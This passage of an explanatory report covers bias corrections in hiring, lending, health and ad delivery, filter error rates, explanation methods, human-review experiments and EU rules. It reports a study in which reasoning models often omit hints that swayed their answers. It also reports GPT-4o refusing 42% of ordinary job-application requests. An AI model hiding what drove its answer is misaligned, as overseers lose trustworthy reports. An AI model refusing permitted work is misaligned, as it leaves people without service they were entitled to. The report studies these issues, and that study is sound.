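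A later test in Japanese had a similar result. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score 60 CVs from 1 to 10 under 12 male and 12 female names. CVs with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. An instruction to disregard name and gender reduced this gap by about 0.02 points, which could be due to chance. The bias is small and the researchers tried only one wording, but they found no sign that the instruction solved the problem.

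Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the difference, which was almost inevitable because only the name distinguished the male and female versions. Real CVs contain other demographic clues. When Karvonen and Marks added a college affiliation to anonymous CVs, models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges.

The evidence on further training is less direct. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the candidate's name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced candidates with distinctively white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap.

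Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later rounds of training reversed the bias. But they compared finished products that differ in many other ways, so they could not isolate the cause. If they are right, training can overcorrect a bias. A small OpenAI model from 2024 favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and an OpenAI model from 2026 showed no clear gap.

Karvonen and Marks had more success with internal edits. At each of its layers, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. They averaged the activations for texts that signalled different races or sexes, and the difference between two averages gave them a direction associated with race or sex. While the model ran, they moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction:

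**new activation = old activation − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction**

If the averages for two groups lie at 2 and 6, the edit moves every activation to 4 along that direction and leaves the rest of its content unchanged. In the realistic prompts, this reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. It also worked when the college was the only clue to race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The experiments covered only two races and two sexes, and the prompts typically lacked a detailed job description. A deployer that can reach a model only through a vendor's interface cannot make such edits.

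*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compares all three approaches, but on a different bias. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six open models preferred a continuation in standard American English to an equally fluent one in African American English. The researchers tried prompting, light further training, and steering, which adds a direction for the dialect to the activations in four layers. Steering improved the match between context and continuation about twice as much as the best alternative and largely preserved fluency in standard English. The test measures which sentence a model prefers, so it remains unclear whether steering would also make hiring decisions fairer.

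Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) report in *Steer Like the LLM* that steering methods, which edit a model's internals, often control its behaviour less well than prompting does. Editing may be better suited to reducing bias in hiring, because the aim is to remove information, and an instruction to ignore a name leaves the name in the text.

### Filters that block harmful outputs

A chatbot's operator can also block an answer after the model produces it. An output filter is usually a second model that reads the answer, often with the request, and estimates how likely the answer is to break a written policy, for example by explaining how to make a weapon. If the estimate passes a threshold, the user sees a refusal. Some systems also filter requests before the main model processes them.

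Lowering a filter's blocking threshold catches more harmful material but also blocks more harmless material. Because harmful requests are usually rare, wrong blocks can easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose 0.1% of a million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It would block 950 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
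|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Blocked | 950 | 4,995 |
| Let through | 50 | 994,005 |

Of the 5,945 blocks, 4,995 are errors, a false discovery rate of 84%. Catching 99% of the harmful requests would lower this rate only to about 83%. Cutting the share of harmless requests that are blocked to 0.05% would lower it to about 34%.

Another option is to check blocked requests a second time, more carefully. If this second check upholds 95% of the correct blocks and 10% of the wrong ones, about 36% of the remaining blocks are errors, but the share of harmful requests caught falls from 95% to 90%.

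The same filter looks almost perfect on a benchmark with 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, where it makes 475 correct blocks and two or three wrong ones. A deployer therefore needs to measure wrong blocks on its own traffic and decide how many it will accept, given the harm the filter prevents. Losing one harmless answer in 200 may be acceptable to stop weapons instructions but not to keep mild insults off a benefits website.

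Hoffstedde and colleagues found a much higher refusal rate by accident. In their test of name removal, a privacy tool replaced each name with a placeholder for a private person. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, refused 42% of the resulting requests, although all were about ordinary job applications. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o's content safety filter, but they did not test whether a separate filter or the model's own training caused the refusals. The figure comes from one model and one placeholder, so it does not indicate how often requests are refused in ordinary use. Still, a correction for gender bias made the system unusable in this test, so organisations should test their measures together.

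Wrong blocks may also affect some groups more than others. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites three studies from 2019 to 2022 that documented dialect bias in detecting hate speech or toxicity. In its own tests, models gave different sentiment labels (positive, negative or neutral) to the African American English and standard English versions of the same tweet in 15% to 53% of cases. These results suggest that a change of dialect can alter how a model classifies a text. They are not error rates for filters, because imperfect translation may explain some of the differences and negative sentiment is different from harm.

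An overall error rate can hide such a gap. Suppose a tenth of the million requests are in a dialect for which the filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests instead of 0.5%. The overall rate of wrong blocks rises only to 0.65%, but 31% of the wrong blocks affect speakers of that dialect.

### Faulty labels, new populations and staff

A benchmark measures accuracy against its labels, even when the labels are wrong. Suppose six of the 30 people in group B with negative labels were good candidates whom a prejudiced manager turned away. Reweighing gives more weight to the ten people who got an interview, but the model still learns from those six rejections as if they were correct. If the employer tests the model on the same kind of records, inviting candidates like those six counts as an error and lowers its measured accuracy.

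Benchmark data also becomes outdated. Two of the health datasets that Criscuolo and colleagues used date from 1988 and 1996. Even a correction based on recent data can stop working when the applicants change. If group B's scores rise next year, the employer's threshold of 52 will select a larger share of group B than of group A.

Hashky and Ragan warn that the setting in which an organisation uses a system can introduce bias even when the algorithm is technically fair. Suppose a corrected model recommends 40% of each group for interview, and managers then invite 90% of the recommended people in group A but only 70% of those in group B. The invitation rates are 36% and 28%, which give an impact ratio of 0.78, below the four-fifths warning level. The employer would find this disparity only by counting the invitations.

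## Experiments on whether explanations and human review catch errors

Managers choosing whom to interview can undo part of a bias correction, but they can also catch a model's mistakes. Explanations are meant to help them judge when to distrust the model's advice. An explanation can also help someone who was refused a loan discover that the lender had the wrong income on file and contest the decision. Nearly all the experiments test explanations on reviewers, so an explanation that doesn't help reviewers may still help an applicant challenge an error.

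### Explaining a refused loan

A hypothetical lender scores applications on income and debt, and approves those that score at least 50. One applicant earns €22,000, owes €6,000 and scores 45. Another earns €30,000, owes nothing and scores 70. The table also gives the scores for each applicant's income combined with the other's debt.

| | No debt | Debt of €6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €30,000 | 70 | 65 |
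| Income of €22,000 | 60 | 45 |

One way to reduce opacity is to use a model simple enough to read, such as a short list of points for each input. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a more flexible version. Its developer trains many small decision trees, each using only one input or one pair of inputs, and adds up their results. This produces a curve for each input and a grid for each chosen pair. If one applicant scores 25 points lower than another, for example, the model might show that the applicant lost 10 points for lower income, 5 for debt and another 10 for having both. These figures are exact because the curves and grids are the model itself. However, if the model has dozens of inputs, a caseworker would have dozens of curves to read.

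Shapley attribution, the method behind SHAP, works with any model. It starts from the comparison applicant's score of 70, changes one input at a time, and averages each input's effect over every possible order of changes.

| Order of changes | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 70 to 60: −10 | 60 to 45: −15 |
| Debt, then income | 65 to 45: −20 | 70 to 65: −5 |
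| Average | −15 | −10 |

The 10 points for having both problems are split equally between the two inputs. The result depends on which applicant is used for comparison. If the second applicant had also earned €22,000, the attribution for income would be zero. SHAP averages over many comparison cases. When there are many inputs, there are too many orders to try, so it usually estimates the result.

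A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. If the score changes at a constant rate between the values in the first table, the lender can tell the applicant that they would have been approved with €2,000 more income. With a debt of €6,000, an extra €8,000 of income adds 20 points, so €2,000 adds the missing five. Paying off €2,000 of debt would have the same effect, which the attributions of −15 and −10 do not show. The lender can check either statement by running the model again. But the lender also chooses which counterfactual to disclose, and a counterfactual can be true even if the rule it describes is unfair.

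### Reasons written by language models

A general-purpose language model can write out its reasoning before answering. This reasoning is faithful if it mentions whatever influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as a suggested answer or information about the grading. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases, and Young measured how often the reasoning acknowledged this.

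The share of hints that models acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young cites an earlier test that found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. Models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that invited them to agree with someone, but only 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency.

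All these rates depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. In related work, Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, and the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. A keyword can also appear without an admission of influence. Either way, an applicant or caseworker who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

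Stated reasons can still be useful evidence. If they mention a candidate's religion, the employer knows to investigate. But religion may have affected the result even when the reasons leave it out, as race and sex did in the CV experiments by Karvonen and Marks. Changing that detail and running the model again tests for this more directly.

### When people can see how a model works

People who understand a model do not necessarily notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four online experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. The researchers varied whether the model used two inputs or eight, and whether participants saw its formula or only its predictions.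 The two-input formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input model. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model.

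The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the formula priced it far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, had the same result. The reported test statistics imply differences of about 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely participants' answers varied). These effects are fairly small, but they are the opposite of what advocates of transparency would expect.

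The other two experiments suggest that people overlooked the odd layout because they were busy with the numbers. In the third, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they learned about the model, and seeing the formula then made no significant difference to how well they corrected the model's errors. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning moved their estimates away from the model's inflated price by about a third of a standard deviation. Among those who saw it, the formula no longer made people significantly worse at correcting the model's error.

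The participants were members of the public who were paid a flat fee and used one simple model, so professionals with more at stake may behave differently. The researchers also used the model's formula to work out which apartments it would overprice. A developer or auditor could do the same to find likely failures before launch.

A randomised trial in 13 American states tested AI explanations on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. They then received predictions from a standard model and a systematically biased one, and about half also saw image-based explanations.

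| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations helped by an estimated 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The result is therefore consistent with explanations preventing more than half the harm or none of it. The trial ran from April 2022 to January 2023 and used image-based explanations, so it did not test the written reasons that today's language models give.

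Newer medical studies tend to measure the overall benefit of AI advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians listed a correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 12.3 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 22.6. This gain is useful, but it does not measure how often physicians rejected wrong advice.

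The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes similar gaps. In one trial with 121 clinicians, the researchers intended the AI's advice to be correct, so the trial could not measure whether clinicians caught errors. In 102,059 real online consultations, clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time, but they had seen the list, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the list was right.

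### Professionals who received biased advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether human oversight prevents discrimination in hiring and lending. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked without AI. Another third received advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from a "fair" model that did not.

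The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier done a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done, so they had a financial reason to choose well, although the sums were small.

The researchers told the professionals that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate. The screen also graded each characteristic with plus and minus signs, such as two pluses for a man and two minuses for a woman. Even so, the professionals were as likely to follow this model as the fair one. They had favoured women without AI, but discriminated against women and Italians when they had the generic model's advice. The fair model removed the gender bias but did not reduce the bias by nationality.

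The professionals did not follow either model's advice closely. Even when the model graded one applicant two steps higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, so some may have accepted the generic model's bias toward men because they thought they would earn more. In interviews after the experiment, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

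In its summary, the European Commission (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and "may even perpetuate it". The experiment supports the first claim, but whether it supports the second depends on what human oversight is compared with. Professionals made decisions that were worse for women when they used the generic model than when they worked alone. However, an automated system would have picked the higher-graded applicant every time, so the professionals probably weakened the model's bias.

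### Screening CVs with biased advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, found that people followed AI recommendations much more closely. Its 528 online participants screened candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round they saw five men. Two white and two non-white candidates were about equally qualified, and the fifth was unqualified. Participants had four minutes to choose three, so almost every valid choice favoured one racial group.

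The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations, taking the moderate levels of bias from tests of real language models. In the severe conditions, the AI recommended only white or only non-white candidates. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

| AI advice | Recommendations favouring white candidates | Participants who chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
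| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 74% | 75.0% |
| Moderately favoured non-white candidates | 26% | 25.0% |
| Recommended only white candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Recommended only non-white candidates | 0% | 9.3% |

Participants copied the AI's moderate bias almost exactly and resisted its severe bias only a little. For low-status jobs, 84.8% chose mostly white candidates when the AI recommended only white candidates, and 13.8% did so when it recommended only non-white ones. In some conditions, even participants who considered the advice poor followed it, though the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

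The 90% figure probably overstates how often people would accept bad advice about unequal candidates. The four serious candidates were equally good, so people could use the AI's recommendation to break the tie without choosing someone worse. This is still a concern for employers, because many small preferences between equal candidates add up to a large gap. The sample may also make reviewers look more careful than they were, because Wilson and colleagues removed the 15% of rounds in which someone picked the unqualified candidate. They then removed others because of an error in the recommendations, leaving 1,526 of the original 2,300.

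The Joint Research Centre's participants were professionals, had money at stake and compared applicants who differed in several ways. Any of these could explain why they followed the AI less. But in both experiments, biased advice changed who was chosen, even though a person made every decision.

### Explanations for people who contest a decision

In EU data protection law, an explanation is meant to help the affected person respond to an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the case about the refused phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that people cannot properly express their view or contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

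The credit company gave the woman information indicating that her credit standing was very good, yet the profile behind the refusal rated her as not creditworthy. The Court held that the company must explain the difference. It also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

A counterfactual of the kind the Court suggested would show the woman which data to check and whether correcting them could change the result. The right to see the data comes from another part of the same article of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so she may need to use both parts.

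To test whether explanations help people find and appeal errors, researchers would give them to some refused applicants and not others, then count the errors each group found and the justified appeals that succeeded. The reviewer experiments measured neither. The surveys described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) included benefit recipients among over 3,200 participants in the US and the UK, but they measured attitudes such as trust, and an appeal can correct a wrong decision whether or not the applicant trusts the system. Telling people that they could appeal an AI's welfare decision to a human raised trust only slightly, and benefit recipients remained more sceptical than other people.

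The right that the Court interpreted covers decisions based solely on automated processing, which can include cases where a person formally decides. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court had treated the calculation of a credit score as an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on it. If reviewers nearly always follow a model, this may therefore weaken an organisation's claim that people make its decisions.

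Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more cases of shared decision-making because the decision need not be fully automated. As quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, it requires the deployer of most listed high-risk systems to explain "the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. A person has a right to this explanation when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

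The Act sets separate duties for oversight. Under Article 14, the tools a provider builds in must let people understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, the deployer's overseers need competence, training and authority. Oversight can have aims besides catching errors. *Better together* counts accountability and empathy among the aspects of fairness that oversight may serve.

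An amendment in July 2026 changed several of the dates.

| Rule | Who benefits or acts | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | People subject to automated decisions | Already applies |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers, who must support staff's understanding of AI | Already applies, in a version amended in July 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and credit |
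| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by decisions that use high-risk systems | Originally 2 August 2026; position now uncertain |

The new 2027 date applies to Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the Act, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives its original date as 2 August 2026, so on that reading it already applies. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those delayed, which makes it doubtful that anyone can use the right in Article 86 before December 2027.

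The amended Article 4 of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires organisations to support their staff's AI literacy but not to guarantee any particular level. The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendment took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

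### Conditions for useful review

How often reviewers overrule a model doesn't show whether they can tell its errors from its correct decisions. In the invented benefits office, the model flagged 320 people in group B, half of them wrongly. Suppose investigators clear 60% of the wrong flags and 20% of the correct ones. That leaves 64 wrong flags and 128 correct ones, so the share that are wrong falls from a half to a third. If they instead clear 40% of each kind, 96 of each remain and the share is still a half. Investigators overrule the model 128 times in both cases, but only in the first do they clear wrong flags at a higher rate than correct ones.

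Review can also affect groups unequally. Suppose investigators clear 60% of the wrong flags in group A but only 40% in group B. The false positive rates fall from 5% to 2% in group A and from 10% to 6% in group B. Eligible people in both groups are better off, but those in group B go from being twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in group A to three times as likely.

Investigators need information that the model lacks or has misinterpreted to tell right flags from wrong ones. For example, a payslip can reveal an error in an income figure that rechecking the figure alone cannot. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews thought they were better than AI at judging an applicant's particular circumstances. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it because it gave them the same data as the model.

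The order in which reviewers see information may also matter. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them the model's, and warning them about unusual cases. The evidence for warnings is stronger because the researchers randomly assigned them within one experiment, whereas the evidence for judging first comes from comparing separate experiments that differed in other ways. DWP goes further and doesn't show its employees the score at all, which prevents them from copying it but also withholds any useful information it contains.

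Reviewers need enough time to look at the evidence. The University of Washington researchers set a four-minute limit to resemble real screening, which left about one minute for each qualified candidate. They did not vary the limit, so their study cannot show how much extra time would help. An office could test this by giving some investigators more time than others for the same kind of file.

The evidence for general bias training is weak. In the University of Washington study, some participants took a test of unconscious racial associations, similar to those in workplace training, before they screened candidates. They chose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about 13% more often, but no individual comparison was statistically significant. Hiring experience and familiarity with AI did not clearly help either. Training people on the specific errors of the system they use may work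 better, but neither hiring experiment tested this.

Reviewers also need authority to overrule the model and guidance on when to do so. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed asked for such guidance and were unwilling to challenge their employer's rules. They also wanted feedback on how their decisions turned out, because without it they could not tell whether they or the AI had been right. A benefits office can provide some of this feedback by mixing into investigators' caseloads files whose correct outcome it already knows, including some that the model got wrong. It can then count how many right and wrong flags each investigator clears in each group, and discuss the mistakes with them.

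## Corrections measured in working systems: hospital risk scores and housing adverts

Most evidence on corrections comes from old datasets and recruited participants, but researchers have also studied two corrections to American systems already in use. One changed what a hospital risk score predicts, after researchers found that the score understated Black patients' needs. The other changed how Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, delivers housing adverts. Researchers tested the hospital correction on patients' past records and the advert correction by buying adverts.

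### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. Places are scarce, so a commercial model scores patients and the programme considers those who score highest. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one such model at a large teaching hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically flagged patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme.

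The model predicted how much each patient's care would cost without using race, and it was about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But cost is a poor measure of illness when some patients have less access to care. Suppose two patients have the same five chronic illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other cannot get time off work for appointments and costs $10,000. A perfect prediction of cost ranks the first patient higher, although both are equally ill. In the hospital's records, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

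As a result, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic identification, they had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients (4.8 on average, against 3.8). The researchers simulated a selection without this gap by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

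Changing what the model predicted removed part of the bias. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the researchers trained a model to predict total cost, and 26.7% when they trained one to predict the number of active chronic illnesses. The developer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients. A revised score that combined predictions of health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

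The 84% describes how the revised score ranks patients in existing records, not whether more Black patients joined a programme or became healthier. For that to happen, hospitals had to install the revised score, doctors had to enrol the patients it ranked higher, and the programme had to help them. Doctors could already depart from the original score, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors' choices offset only a small part of its bias. A count of diagnoses is also an imperfect target, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses.

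Enrolment does not guarantee better health either. In *Health Care Hotspotting* (2020), Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 800 hospital patients in Camden, New Jersey, who used a great deal of care, to a care-management programme or to ordinary care. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the programme group and 61.7% of the ordinary-care group were readmitted. The Camden programme was a different one, and readmission is only one outcome. But a hospital that changes its risk score's target needs to compare enrolment and health by race before and after the change, which the 2019 study did not do.

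### Measuring who sees a housing advert

A landlord who advertises a flat on Facebook can choose the target audience, and Meta's software then selects which people in that audience see the advert. Each time there is space for an advert, the software runs an auction that favours those the viewer seems likely to click on. An advert aimed equally at men and women can therefore be shown mostly to one sex.

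In June 2022, the US government sued Meta over this and over the tools it gave advertisers for choosing audiences. It was the government's first case on algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled at once. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum according to the department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*. It also agreed to stop using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

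The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) defines an advert's eligible audience as everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one advert of any kind on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. The system compares this audience with the people who see the advert. It counts impressions, meaning single displays of an advert, and uses three quantities:

**eligible ratio = impressions of all adverts seen by the group's eligible members in 30 days ÷ impressions of all adverts seen by the whole eligible audience in 30 days**

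**delivery ratio = this advert's impressions shown to the group ÷ all of this advert's impressions**

**variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of the difference between eligible ratio and delivery ratio, ignoring minus signs**

Suppose the eligible ratio is 50% for both men and women, but 40% of the advert's impressions go to men and 60% to women. Each group is 10 percentage points away from its eligible ratio, so the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10%. If the advert had 1,000 impressions, Meta would have to move 100 of them from women to men to match the eligible audience. This measure is unrelated to statistical variance.

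Meta calculates variance separately for sex, which users report themselves, and for race, which it estimates from a person's surname and area. It assigns a person to one of four racial groups (African American, Hispanic, white or other) when the estimated probability for that group reaches 50%.

### What a low variance can hide

An advert can have a low variance and still reach one group far less than it should. Suppose the eligible ratios are 20% Black, 20% Hispanic, 50% white and 10% other, and the advert's impressions are 10% Black, 20% Hispanic, 60% white and 10% other. The variance is again 10%, which meets the looser of the settlement's two thresholds, although the Black share of impressions is half the eligible ratio.

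Measuring sex and race separately can also miss discrimination against people of a particular sex and race. If Black men, Black women, white men and white women each account for a quarter of the eligible impressions, an advert shown equally to Black men and white women, and to no one else, has zero variance on both measures. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer from the advocacy group Upturn, lists such combined discrimination among the harms the system does not address, along with discrimination by disability or national origin.

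Measuring impressions creates another gap. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the example of an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. With an eligible ratio of 50% for each sex, the advert's variance is zero. They recommend measuring reach instead, the number of different people who see the advert.

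The eligible ratio also depends on past advertising. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women, but each woman saw 30 adverts last month and each man saw 20, women's eligible ratio is 60%. A housing advert then counts as perfectly balanced if women account for 60% of its views. This is partly reasonable, because people who use Facebook more have more chances to see any advert. But the baseline would also include any bias in how Meta delivered the earlier adverts. Ebadolahi argues that goals for fair delivery should not depend on earlier delivery.

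### Raising and lowering bids

Meta ranks the adverts in each auction by their total value:

**total value = bid × estimated chance that the viewer acts + quality score**

The advertiser usually sets only a budget, and Meta bids on its behalf. Once an advert is running, the VRS measures its variance at intervals and multiplies later bids by a factor that makes the advert more or less likely to win. In this invented example, a flat is advertised with a bid of $2 per click and a quality score of 0.01, and the strongest competing advert has a total value of 0.055.

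| | Viewer A | Viewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of a click | 3% | 2% |
| Total value without adjustment | 0.070 (wins) | 0.050 (loses) |
| Multiplier | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Total value with adjustment | 0.052 (loses) | 0.058 (wins) |

The part of the system that decides whether to raise or lower a bid receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance, to which Meta has added random noise for privacy. It uses these to predict which adjustment will bring the advert's audience closer to the eligible one. It does not receive the viewer's race or sex.

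Lowering the bid for a viewer in the over-served group and raising it for one in the under-served group both reduce the variance. But lowering the bid reduces the variance even if nobody in the under-served group sees the advert as a result. Raising the bid does show the advert to a viewer in that group, though usually at a higher price, which leaves less of the budget for other viewers.

### The targets and the reviewer

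The settlement required a minimum share of adverts, which the parties call coverage, to have a variance of 10% or less, and a smaller share to have a variance of 5% or less. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the court that these targets would rise in three stages during 2023. The table shows the first and last stages for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions, which made up the vast majority of housing adverts, alongside Meta's reported results for May to August 2024.

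| Measure | Target by April 2023 | Target by December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance within 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance within 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance within 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance within 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The consultancy Guidehouse checked these results every four months. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the government consented. The settlement barred either side from proposing a firm that it had already paid or consulted in the case.

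In *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), Guidehouse reports that its calculations matched Meta's to a tenth of a percentage point on every target. Both sets of calculations started from the same totals for each advert, which Meta had supplied, so this was a check of Meta's arithmetic. Guidehouse could not get the more detailed records behind those totals, so it invented ten days of advert data to examine how Meta sampled audiences, estimated race and added up impressions.

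In the invented data, the results were sensitive to the 50% threshold for assigning race. Guidehouse accepted that threshold because it is common practice. In the real data, the calculation left out some impressions, such as those where Meta did not know the user's sex or area. Guidehouse estimated that even the largest possible effect of the problems in the real data was smaller than the margin by which Meta had beaten its targets.

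Guidehouse could not compare Meta's totals with an independent count. Imana and colleagues note that Guidehouse ran no test adverts and received no information on costs. The settlement required Meta to give Guidehouse whatever it needed to verify the targets, but the targets did not cover price or reach. Meta could therefore pass every review even if adverts on its platforms became more expensive and reached fewer people.

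The table also does not compare these results with adverts outside the system. Some adverts would have had low variance without the VRS, so the 95.1% for sex does not show how much difference the system made.

### Targets that count every advert equally

An advert with a million impressions counts the same towards the targets as one with 1,001. Since 19% of adverts may miss the 10% limit for estimated race, it matters a great deal whether those adverts have many impressions or few.

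Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect from nearly 33,000 political adverts that ran in the United States in 2024 and together received 1.3 billion impressions. They used political adverts because Meta publishes data on them, and assumed that housing adverts follow a similar pattern, with a few very large campaigns and many small ones.

| Share of adverts that may miss the limit | Impressions exempted if these are random adverts | Impressions exempted if these are the largest adverts |
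|---|---|---|
| 19% (estimated race, 10% limit) | 250 million (19%) | 1.03 billion (78.9%) |
| 39% (estimated race, 5% limit) | 517 million (39%) | 1.19 billion (90.3%) |

Meta could therefore have met the race target while leaving nearly four-fifths of impressions uncorrected. This is a calculation of what the targets permitted, and Imana and colleagues present no evidence that Meta exempted its largest advertisers. Meta's results were slightly better when the smallest adverts were excluded. For estimated race, 85.5% of adverts with more than 1,000 impressions were within 10%, compared with 83.8% when Guidehouse included adverts with as few as 300. But an advert with 1,001 impressions is still small, so this comparison is weak evidence about the very largest campaigns.

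Setting separate targets for small, medium and large adverts would close the gap. Publishing the share of impressions that met each limit, as well as the share of adverts, would have been a simpler step. Guidehouse already had the impression counts for each advert.

### Buying the same advert twice

Imana and colleagues tested the VRS from outside by buying pairs of identical adverts, one with the VRS and one without. Real housing adverts must carry a housing label, which switches the VRS on, so the researchers could not run one without it. They instead used adverts for a hair product, golf, two education providers, insurance and a financial product, and labelled one advert in each pair as housing. They ran 36 pairs, one for each combination of six adverts, two characteristics (race and sex) and three audiences.

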